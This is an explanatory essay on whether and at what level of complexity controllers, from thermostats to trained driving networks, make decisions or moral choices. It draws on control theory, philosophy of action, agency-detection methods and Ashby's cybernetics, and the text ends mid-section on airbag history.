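# At what level of complexity does a controller start making moral choices?

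## Controllers, and what the question asks

A controller is a device or program that reads its surroundings through sensors or data and chooses outputs that change them. Examples include a thermostat, the circuit that fires an airbag, the software that drives a robotaxi, and a language model that works through a company's email. "Chooses" here means only that the controller produces one output rather than another. People say that the heating came on, but that the robotaxi decided to brake. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anything in the machines justifies this difference in wording, and about how complex a controller would have to be before its choices could count as moral.

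### The feedback loop and the policy

Most controllers work by feedback, which Bernhardsson's *Introduction to Control* (2020) reduces to comparing the actual result with the desired one, then acting on the difference. A car's cruise control compares the measured speed with the speed the driver set, then adjusts the throttle to correct any difference, such as one caused by a hill. FBSwiki's *Introduction* calls this cycle "sensing, computation and actuation". Engineers call the loop closed because each action alters the next measurement. A toaster on a timer is open loop because it runs for the set time regardless of how brown the bread gets.

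The Honeywell Round, a wall thermostat from 1953, does about as little computation as a controller can. It turns the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warmer. Cruise control needs finer adjustment and commonly uses PID control, which adds together three terms. The proportional term responds to the present error. If a car needs 10 points more throttle on a hill, and this term supplies 5 points for each metre per second of error, the car settles 2 metres per second too slow, because the term supplies extra throttle only while there is an error. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps growing until the shortfall disappears. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it acts slightly ahead of the error.

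Every controller has a policy, which is a rule that maps what the controller has observed to what it does. In symbols, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything observed up to time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The same notation applies whether the policy is stored in a bent strip of metal, three lines of code or a few billion trained numbers. In principle, one could copy any of these policies into an enormous lookup table.

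Planners are further up the scale. A planner predicts where each possible action would lead, rates each predicted outcome and takes the action with the best rating. This is close to what Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook calls a utility-based agent. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024) lays out the textbook's full range of agents, from reflex agents that run on if-then rules to agents that learn. In a trained network, nobody writes the rules or the ratings. Engineers choose a network and a way to score its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs score well. A language-model agent is a trained network whose inputs and outputs are largely text. Other software carries out some of the output as commands, such as running a search, sending a message or deleting a file. The results come back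 to the network as more text, so the loop is closed here too.

### Five meanings of "complexity"

At least five quantities vary along that scale, and "complex" can mean any of them.

One measure of a controller's complexity is the number of outputs available to it in a given situation. A thermostat has two, and a cruise control has as many as there are throttle positions.

Another measure of complexity is the length of the shortest complete description of the controller's behaviour, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. It can differ greatly from the size of the device. If a network with two billion parameters learned to behave exactly like a Honeywell Round thermostat, the thermostat's short rule would fully describe its behaviour. No general procedure computes the shortest description, so in practice engineers know only that it is no longer than the shortest one they have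 found.

Controllers also differ in how much information about the past they store. The simplest thermostat stores none, while a PID controller stores the most recent error and a running total of past errors.

A controller may also possess a model of its world, in the sense of something that predicts what would follow from each action. Such a model can be partial. On the account in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it needs only those properties of the environment that matter for its purpose. Nor does anyone have to install it on purpose. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a policy good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals already encodes one. Their method puts either-or goals to the policy; which alternative it pursues reveals which is the more achievable, and from many such answers one can work out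 the odds that an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the policy can handle sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$, then the error in each recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

That comes to 0.1 for an even chance, a flawless policy and sequences of 51 sub-goals. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover anything about the odds from a policy that is perfect only at immediate goals. Such a controller might still contain a model, but its behaviour does not require one.

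Lastly, a controller may be able to revise its goals. A thermostat cannot, so a person does it instead. Dubberly Design Office describe this as a second loop above the thermostat's own, in which an occupant who finds 68°F too cold moves the setting to 70. Philosophers have put great weight on the capacity to revise one's goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished persons from other agents by their reflection on their own motives.

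These measures can give opposite rankings of a PID cruise control and a learning thermostat of the kind Nest sold in the 2010s, which adjusts its schedule based on when the household turns the dial.

| | PID cruise control | Learning thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at a given moment | Any throttle position | Heating on or off |
| Shortest description | One formula, three constants | A sizeable program and a learned schedule |
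| Memory | A running total and the last error | Weeks of adjustments |
| Model of the world | None | A rough estimate of how fast the house warms |
| Goals | The driver sets the speed | It moves its own target temperature |

The cruise control has far more outputs, but the thermostat is ahead on every other row. Its last advantage is debatable, because it moves the target to match the household's habits, and the manufacturer fixed that aim. Anyone who claims that moral choice begins at some level of complexity therefore needs to say which row they mean.

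### One braking controller, four ways

Automatic emergency braking is a good test case because different machinery can perform the same task. The Indian standard *AIS 185* (2026) describes a system that detects a likely forward collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The driver can override the system at any time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 carmakers had met a pledge to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the cars, vans and pickups they sell in the United States.

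Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car close behind, when a pedestrian steps into the lane 20 metres ahead. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but exposes the people in both cars to a rear-end crash. This danger is real enough that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) for evidence on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

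Version A is a fixed rule. It divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision, here 20 ÷ 15, or 1.33 seconds, and brakes fully if that time is below a threshold. The baseline system in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) has a threshold of 1.4 seconds, so it would brake. Another one-line rule can give a different result. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) includes rules that compare the car's speed with $\sqrt{2ad}$, the highest speed from which braking at rate $a$ stops the car within distance $d$. If $a$ is 8 metres per second squared and there is no safety buffer, that speed is 17.9 metres per second, so a car doing 15 would not brake yet. Neither rule takes account of the car behind.

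Version B is an optimiser with written cost weights. For each braking level $a$ on its list it predicts the outcome and computes

$$J(a) = w_1\,c_{\text{pedestrian}}(a) + w_2\,c_{\text{rear}}(a) + w_3\,c_{\text{comfort}}(a),$$

then applies whichever level has the lowest total. Each $c$ is a predicted cost and each $w$ a weight that a person typed in. Nobody typed in the answer for this pedestrian and this following car. Real systems are often less pure. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, built a collision-avoidance controller that solves a small optimisation problem in real time, with a light neural network supplying one of the quantities in it.

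In version C, a trained network does the whole job. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, trained one in simulation. It takes a grey-scale dashboard image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a single number between −1 and 1, which sets the throttle or the brake. People still wrote the scoring. The safety penalty rises with the square of the car's speed and falls with distance from the pedestrian, and a collision adds a further penalty. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) describes a similar controller, whose penalty starts when time to collision drops below 4 seconds and reaches −0.75 at 2 seconds, with −50 for a crash. These scores shape the network during training, but only the network runs when the pedestrian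 steps out.

Version D writes out reasons before it acts. NVIDIA's driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short causal explanation, and then generates a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. Each stage is conditioned on the ones before it. Speed is no longer an obvious obstacle. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that a smaller successor, which writes reasons only when needed, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera pixels to a path. The car in the example would travel just under three metres in that time.

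A model that writes out reasons may not act on them. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by rewriting the reasoning of four driving models, including *Alpamayo-R1*, before the models produced a path. For example, they replaced "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way was clear. To account for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Rewriting the reasoning changed the paths far less than blanking the cameras did. So "writes out reasons before acting" describes the order of version D's outputs, but leaves open whether it acts for those reasons.

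The versions can also behave alike. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the expert for one training scenario, in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, is a hand-written rule that waits half a second and then brakes steadily at no more than 8 metres per second squared. A network that learned this rule perfectly would brake in the same way in that scenario.

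A single car can contain several kinds of controller. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a simulated car in which conventional software lists at most six manoeuvres and removes the unsafe ones, and a reasoning model picks from the rest. A fixed rule overrides both and brakes hard whenever time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. The reasoning model took about 11 seconds per answer. In Pal's audit of 36 test drives, the car was following the default option, keeping to its lane, 91% of the time. If that car hit someone, it would not be obvious which component the question of moral choice applies to.

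### Three questions and three markers

"Does the controller make moral choices?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the controller decides at all. That depends on what a decision is, and philosophers' accounts range from very permissive to very demanding. The second is whether the decision is a moral one. A chess program might decide on a move that has no moral significance. The third is who is responsible for the result, which can have a clear answer even when the answer to the other two is no. Hardly anyone thinks version A decides, but if its threshold was badly set and a pedestrian died, there would be a manufacturer to hold responsible.

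People who say that a robotaxi decides and a thermostat doesn't tend to appeal to one of three markers. Some point to degrees of freedom, the number of different outputs the controller can produce in a given situation. Version A can brake or not brake, while version D can trace any path the car could physically follow. Others point to learning, because people wrote version A's rules, whereas training produced version C's policy. The third marker is opacity, or how hard it is for a given observer to predict or explain what a controller does from its workings. A mechanic with a pocket calculator can predict version A, but an engineer who has every number inside version C may have no better way to predict it than to run it.

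All three tend to rise together from version A to version D, so it is hard to tell from everyday examples which one people are responding to. But they can vary separately. For example, a network trained to output only "brake" or "don't brake" has the origins of version C and the two outputs of version A. If version A is sealed in a box with no documentation, it becomes opaque to the driver, even though the firm that made it knows it is one line of code.

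## What counts as a decision

A robotaxi decided to brake only if braking was something it did, rather than something that happened to it. Philosophers have therefore mostly approached decisions by studying action. Their accounts range from one on which a thermostat has beliefs to one on which no machine yet built acts.

### Beliefs, desires and open questions

Most modern work starts from Donald Davidson, whose papers, beginning in the 1960s, are the basis of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory of action. On this theory, an event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. A driver brakes because she wants to avoid hitting a pedestrian and believes braking will do that. If her braking also spills a passenger's coffee, she has spilled it, but not intentionally.

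The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Such cases are the standard theory's most persistent problem. Likewise, finding a belief-like state inside a driving network would not show that the network decided to brake, because the state would also have to cause the braking in the right way. This concern applies to version D of the braking controller, since tests by Manalu and colleagues suggest that such models may not act on the reasons they write.

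On the standard theory, a thermostat makes no decisions unless the state of its metal strip counts as a belief. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would exclude dogs as well as versions A to C. Version D produces language, but few would take that alone as proof that it has beliefs. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) concludes that AI agents in general do not qualify, because they are not known to have the mental states the theory requires. But that leaves open whether they do have them. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann have argued that accurate beliefs might help a language model predict text, which would make whether it has beliefs largely an empirical question.

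For Alfred Mele, to decide is to form an intention that settles a question about what to do. If deciding to brake is itself an intentional action, it seems to require a prior intention to decide to brake, and anyone who has that intention has already made up their mind. Mele avoids this problem by holding that the prior intention is only to settle whether to brake.

A decision needs an open question and something that aims to settle it. A practised driver may stop at a red light without ever having an open question, in which case, on this account, she acts without deciding. Neither a thermostat nor version A has an open question. Version B is harder to place. While it compares its braking levels, the software has options but no answer. It runs the comparison because the program has reached that line, and it seems to have no aim of reaching an answer.

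### Can a thermostat believe anything?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He thought a definition of belief that works for complicated machines should also cover the simplest ones, though he did not think anyone needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to a thermostat to understand it.

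Daniel Dennett turned a similar thought into a general method, the intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict it from physics. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" really is a system with beliefs and desires. A falling stone doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't help explain the parabola that Newton's laws predict. A thermostat just about qualifies, and Dennett called it the simplest artefact that does.

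Many philosophers find this too easy, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer, or even on the observer's ignorance. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that success with the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. List then sets three conditions for free will: the system has goals and something like beliefs, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

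The controllers differ most on the last condition. A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened in similar circumstances with it. A controller meets the condition if the best explanation of its actions sometimes cites such a high-level state instead of the low-level machinery. Version A fails, since "it wants to protect the pedestrian" adds nothing to "time to collision fell below 1.4 seconds". With a large driving network, "it took the pedestrian to be about to cross" might explain the braking across thousands of different camera images, while a record of the network's internal numbers would explain it for only one. List doesn't claim that any present system meets all three conditions, and finding out whether this network does would take experiments on it.

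### Dretske's learning requirement

Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action when an inner state causes it because of what that state means, not merely when it is useful to describe it that way. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) breaks this into three conditions: an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment; the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state; and it learns this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that tries red pellets and finds them palatable learns to peck when its visual system registers them. The visual state then causes pecking because it indicates food.

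A thermostat meets the first condition because the bend in its strip correlates with the temperature. It fails the second because the manufacturer made the connection between the strip and the heater. Versions A and B also fail the second condition. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be privileged over evolution or design. One reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin calls this unsatisfying, and it assumes what is in dispute. Butlin sees more promise in the idea that an agent must be partly independent of what its designers knew, though he grants that this requirement needs a fuller defence.

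Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It outputs "panda" because a certain pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets all three conditions, yet it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin adds that an agent must behave instrumentally, producing some outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet could never learn to do this, because its outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

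Systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a numerical reward and each output affects the next input, can. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much future reward follows from action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount on the future and $Q(s',a')$ is what the system currently expects from the most promising move open to it next. If the new state turns out to be a good one to be in, the action that led there gains value, even if it earned nothing itself. Over many repetitions the credit travels back along the whole chain of actions.

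Version C of the braking controller qualifies because it learned from rewards and penalties in simulated driving. If it slows early, it does so because slowing early led to better results. Version D would qualify if it were trained with rewards for how whole drives turn out, but not if it learned by copying recorded human driving, which is the kind of learning AlexNet did.

### Chemotaxis

Bacteria are a useful test because they are alive but very simple. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. This behaviour is called chemotaxis, and its control policy isn't much more complicated than a thermostat's.

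Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account of minimal agency the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, hold that the bacterium is still an agent because it is a unit distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself, and acts according to a goal, which is to go on existing. It doesn't need to represent that goal, because its metabolism has to keep it going from moment to moment. On this account, artificial systems, including all four braking versions, are not agents, and adding complexity would not make them agents. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right, no level of complexity is enough for a controller to start making decisions, at least if it doesn't have to keep itself alive.

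*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023) explains why one might doubt that even a bacterium acts. Suppose its behaviour is $B = f(\Gamma)$, where $\Gamma$ is everything it senses. If a computer could calculate $f$, an algorithm could contain every response in advance, and natural selection could have built that algorithm. Selection would then have "pre-decided" what the bacterium does, and the bacterium would no more cause its own swimming than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing. For Desmond, agency begins where the inherited programme doesn't settle what to do and the organism has to weigh several goals against each other. But Desmond also uses chemotaxis to illustrate such weighing, so even within this paper it can be read either as agency or as a pre-decided response.

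### The engineer's decision

Desmond's lawnmower suggests another view of the thermostat, that its switching is a decision, but one that someone else made. The argument has four premises.

1. A response comes from a decision only if someone or something modelled the problem, meaning the situations that might arise, the available responses and their results.
2. The thermostat models nothing. Its strip bends as the room cools, and the bend closes a contact.
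3. The engineer did model the problem, and the thermostat's mechanism is her model in physical form.
4. A decision belongs to whoever did the modelling behind it.

It follows that switching the heating on is a decision made by the engineer, or perhaps by the engineer and the occupant together, since the occupant chose the temperature. This is an odd way to talk, but it makes some sense. A shopkeeper who fits a lock that closes at ten has decided that the door will be shut at ten, even if he is asleep by then.

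The bacterium is a problem for the argument. Natural selection doesn't model anything, so premise 3 has no counterpart in the bacterium's case, and chemotaxis counts as nobody's decision. A thermostat and a bacterium could follow the same rule, and only the thermostat's switching would be a decision. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then whether a device's behavior is a decision depends only on the device's history, not on how it works.

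It also matters that the engineer settled a rule without thinking about this particular evening. That makes little difference for a thermostat, because anyone who knows the rule knows what it will do on any evening. But the engineer who set version B's cost weights would have had to do the calculation to know how hard it would brake for this pedestrian with that car behind. Version C's engineers were further removed from the case, because they modelled how to score the results of braking. Premise 2 may also fail. Richens and colleagues proved that capable enough policies contain a model of their environment, so some of the modelling may be in the controller.

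The most familiar objection is that parents and teachers also shape someone who later makes choices, often with great care and with particular situations in mind, yet nobody concludes that a grown woman's decisions are her mother's. List makes the general point that judges don't ask whether a defendant controlled everything that formed his character, because by that standard nobody would be responsible for anything. So premise 4 cannot rest on shaping alone.

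Defenders reply that engineers, unlike parents, can fix the response. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) argues similarly that the more of a system's dispositions are there from the start, the more its designer still controls what it does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) extends the point to current AI in general, arguing that it lacks genuine agency partly because it works within objectives that people programmed in advance. But a system can have a fixed objective without having fixed responses. A chess program's makers give it an objective, and it regularly beats them with moves they did not foresee. The engineer's-decision argument looks right for the thermostat and for version A, where the specification settles every output, but it gets weaker the more the specification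 leaves open.

### Comparing two descriptions

Two groups of researchers have tried to replace arguments of this kind with procedures. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. A "device" explanation is a table that gives a response for each input. An "agent" explanation is a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best step towards it.

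Their test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves one square at a time.

1. For the device explanation, the observer considers every table that maps what is in front of the triangle and its last move to a next move. There are 24 such situations and four moves, so there are $4^{24}$ tables, more than $10^{14}$.
2. For the agent explanation, the observer considers four goals, one per balloon, works out the shortest routes and allows for a rate of mistakes.
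3. Averaging over all the tables gives the probability $M_d$ that a device would produce the observed moves. Averaging over the goals gives the same figure, $M_g$, for an agent.
4. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The agent explanation includes so few goals that it concentrates its predictions on far fewer paths than the device explanation, so it gains more support when the triangle follows one of them. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favored the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, so a system can count as an agent even if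 it pursues its goal inefficiently.

The odds also depend heavily on what the observer assumes about goals. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away to another. An observer who allows for changes of goal gets odds of hundreds of trillions to one that the triangle is an agent, while one who assumes a single goal gets odds of about a trillion to one that it is a device.

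Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is clearly an agent by comparison. It can play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Version C would also count as an agent, unless it had learned something as simple as version A's rule, in which case the short table would describe it equally well.

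### Changing what the output does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found two faults in this approach. When a system has only a couple of possible outputs, there is almost nothing to compress, so the comparison reveals little about very simple systems. The approach also considers only what the system actually did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. They instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

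They illustrate it with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. The test goes like this:

1. Pick the variables. Here they are the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
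2. Change how one of them works, and give the mouse the chance to find out. For instance, put the cheese on the left nine times in ten.
3. See whether the mouse's rule for moving changes. A mouse that wants cheese now goes left.
4. Repeat the change after cutting the link between the mouse's move and everything that follows from it. If the mouse's rule no longer responds, then it was adapting for the sake of results, and the move is a decision.
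5. To find the goal, cut other links. If position no longer affects the chance of cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so position mattered to it only as a means. It cares about cheese for its own sake.

If a thermostat's heater is replaced with a cooling unit, the thermostat still switches the unit on when the room gets cold, and the room gets colder. Its behaviour doesn't change, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling unit. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, which comes close to the engineer's-decision argument by different reasoning. They say the same of most learned policies. A policy is frozen once training stops, so in general only the policy together with its training process counts as an agent.

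For the braking controllers, suppose a car gets new tyres that skid under full braking, so that gentler braking would stop it sooner. Version A still brakes fully. Version B switches to gentler braking if it measures how well its brakes work and updates its predictions; otherwise, an engineer has to update them. Version C continues to brake as it was trained to. Version D might adapt if it received this information in a form it could use. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, ranks language models high because people can teach them things in the prompt, without retraining. For example, an email agent can stop pressing the "archive" button after reading that it now deletes messages. However, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that language models may also change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt.

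A simple controller can pass the test. A thermostat would cope with the cooling unit if it had one extra rule, which swaps its two outputs when the room keeps cooling while the heater is on. A network with billions of parameters might still fail if those parameters are frozen.

One could also say that the improved thermostat hasn't adapted, because it is following a slightly longer fixed rule. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such disagreement is unavoidable, because any verdict on agency depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which causal variables one uses, what one accepts as a real goal and which changes in behaviour one counts as adaptation. The standard for goals matters because even a thermostat stuck at 20°C can be described as wanting 20°C. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may go too far. An investigator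 who wants to know why a whole product line fails in cold weather has good reason to put the designers inside the boundary, but a repairer with one faulty unit does not.

### Where the accounts part over the braking controllers

The table applies each account to the thermostat and the four braking controllers. None of the accounts covers the braking controllers, so those verdicts are inferred from each account's definition.

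| Account | Thermostat | A: fixed rule | B: optimiser | C: trained network | D: writes reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Mele | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Dennett | Barely | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin's amendment to Dretske | No | No | No | Yes | Depends on its training |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
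| Kenton and colleagues | Only with its designers | Only with its designers | If it updates its predictions | Only with its training | For changes it can take in |

Whether version B or version C ranks higher depends on the test. Dretske and Butlin favour C because it learned. Kenton and colleagues' test can favour B, and so does the definition in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), on which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. B does this for every braking level on its list, while C may or may not do it. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) combines learning and modelling outcomes, and argues that reinforcement learners which also search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. Neither B nor C fits that description, but a planner that learned by reinforcement would.

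Dung replaces a single verdict with scores on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without human help), planning and intentionality. An emergency braking system scores fairly well on efficacy, though the driver's ability to override it lowers the score. Version C scores higher than version A on planning because it learned to give up something now for a better result later. Dung is stricter than Butlin about reasons. Searching ahead with a model shows only a high level of goal-directedness, and Dung's proposal for intentional agency adds beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. Version D puts a reason into words before it brakes, but that doesn't show that it could consider the reason and reject it.

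## Does having more options make a controller a decider?

Mele's account of deciding requires an open question, and List's conditions for free will include having alternatives. Both suggest that a decider must have more than one possible action. A thermostat has two outputs and a robotaxi has thousands, so perhaps having more options makes the robotaxi a decider.

The argument for this view goes as follows.

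1. To choose is to pick from alternatives, so something that can do only one thing chooses nothing.
2. Every output that a controller can produce in a situation is an alternative open to it.
3. A controller with more outputs therefore has more alternatives.
4. Having enough alternatives is all it takes to choose.

It follows that a controller with enough outputs makes choices. The threshold need not be exact, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. This view fits how people assign blame, since they rarely blame someone for doing the only thing they could. It also needs no theory of belief or desire, and an engineer could apply it from a data sheet.

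Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, supports the first premise. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a controller that chooses between two alternatives must be able to represent at least two possibilities. This makes alternatives necessary for choosing, but the argument holds only if they are also sufficient.

### Counting outputs in bits

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, defined the variety of a set as the number of distinguishable elements in it, often expressed as a logarithm to base 2. Measured this way, a controller with $N$ outputs has a variety of $\log_2 N$ bits. Two outputs make one bit, and each doubling adds another. The bits of independent controls add up, so a throttle with 16 positions (4 bits) and a steering wheel with 64 (6 bits) have 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits.

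Ashby used an example of two prisoners of war to show that the information a message carries depends on which other messages could have been sent. Each man's wife receives the message "I am well". One captor lets prisoners report that they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill, while the other permits only "I am well". The first wife learns something about her husband's health, but the second learns only that her husband is alive. Similarly, a braking command gives information about how a controller responded to the road only if the controller could have produced a different command.

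The number of options a controller has depends on which differences an observer counts. Ashby's semaphore has two arms with eight positions each, which makes 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. A throttle that moves continuously has a finite number of settings only once someone decides how finely to divide its range. A language model has a finite but enormous number of possible replies. If it writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the possibilities amount to about 1,660 bits. That figure is the same when the prompt asks for 17 × 23, which has only one correct answer.

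### A landmine, a valve and a juror

A controller with few options can do more harm than one with many. A pressure-fired landmine has one bit of output, because it either explodes or doesn't. An airbag trigger also has one bit. According to Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety publisher, the bag inflates once sensors detect a frontal crash equivalent to a change in speed of about 10 mph. Both devices can kill. A garden fountain valve with 256 positions has 8 bits of output, but at worst it wets the path.

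Someone who thinks choosing requires enough outputs can accept all this, since their claim wasn't about what is at stake, and can still say that the landmine has too few outputs to choose anything. But a juror who votes "guilty" or "not guilty" also has one bit of output, and a verdict is clearly a decision. Any threshold low enough to include the juror also includes the landmine. A threshold of two to eight bits excludes the juror but includes the valve.

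The juror may have more than two options, since she could abstain, ask for more time or walk out, but her vote would still be a decision if the court locked her in a booth with two buttons.

### Discretion

The fountain valve has a specification that assigns one position to each reading of a pressure sensor. Over a windy afternoon it might pass through all 256 positions, but at any given reading only one of them is correct. Its discretion, meaning the outputs that remain open once everything its makers and users specified has been applied, is therefore nil. If $S(x)$ is the set of outputs that the specification permits in situation $x$, then

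$$\text{discretion}(x) = \log_2 |S(x)|,$$

and for the valve this is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

Ashby called this kind of reduction a constraint, and British traffic lights were one of his examples. Three lamps that can each be on or off have eight combinations, or 3 bits. Only four occur, which leaves 2 bits. Since these four also come in a fixed order, the current combination determines the next one, and only the timing is undetermined.

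| | Bits of output | Bits of discretion | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | 1 | 0 | A life |
| Fountain valve | 8 | 0 | A wet path |
| Fountain valve, any of 32 positions allowed | 8 | 5 | A wet path |
| Traffic light, next combination | 3 | 0 | Lives |
| Juror in a close case | 1 | 1 | Someone's liberty |

Unlike the number of outputs, discretion distinguishes the juror from the landmine. But a controller can have discretion without making a decision. Suppose the valve's maker allows any of 32 positions at a given reading, and the software picks one at random. The valve now has 5 bits of discretion, but it would be odd to say that it decided on position 117, since the maker had decided that any of the 32 would do.

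A task can also require a good deal of judgement when it leaves zero bits of choice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol with one who may take any five. With 30 men to pick from, the second sergeant has 142,506 possible patrols, or about 17 bits of choice. The first has only one possible patrol, or zero bits, if only one group of five fits the order. Yet the first sergeant has the harder job, because he has to work out what counts as experience and who has the most of it. His orders determine the right answer but, unlike the valve's specification, don't give him a method for finding it.

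Version B of the braking controller is closer to the valve. Its cost weights determine one best braking level, except when there are ties, and its program contains the method for finding that level, so it has no discretion. Version C's makers specified only the scoring. Many networks could have scored equally well but braked differently in situations the training did not cover, so the specification doesn't fully determine how Version C brakes in those situations.

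### Who set the airbag's trade-off

An airbag trigger has no discretion, so people must have decided whether to protect one person at the risk of endangering another. In the United States, several institutions shared that decision.

In 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore seat belts, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. The following year the agency amended its crash-protection standard to phase in automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in every car built after 1 September 1997. Because so many people didn't buckle up, manufacturers had to design the first airbags to protect an unbelted man of average size in a severe crash, and those bags inflated at 140 to 200 mph.

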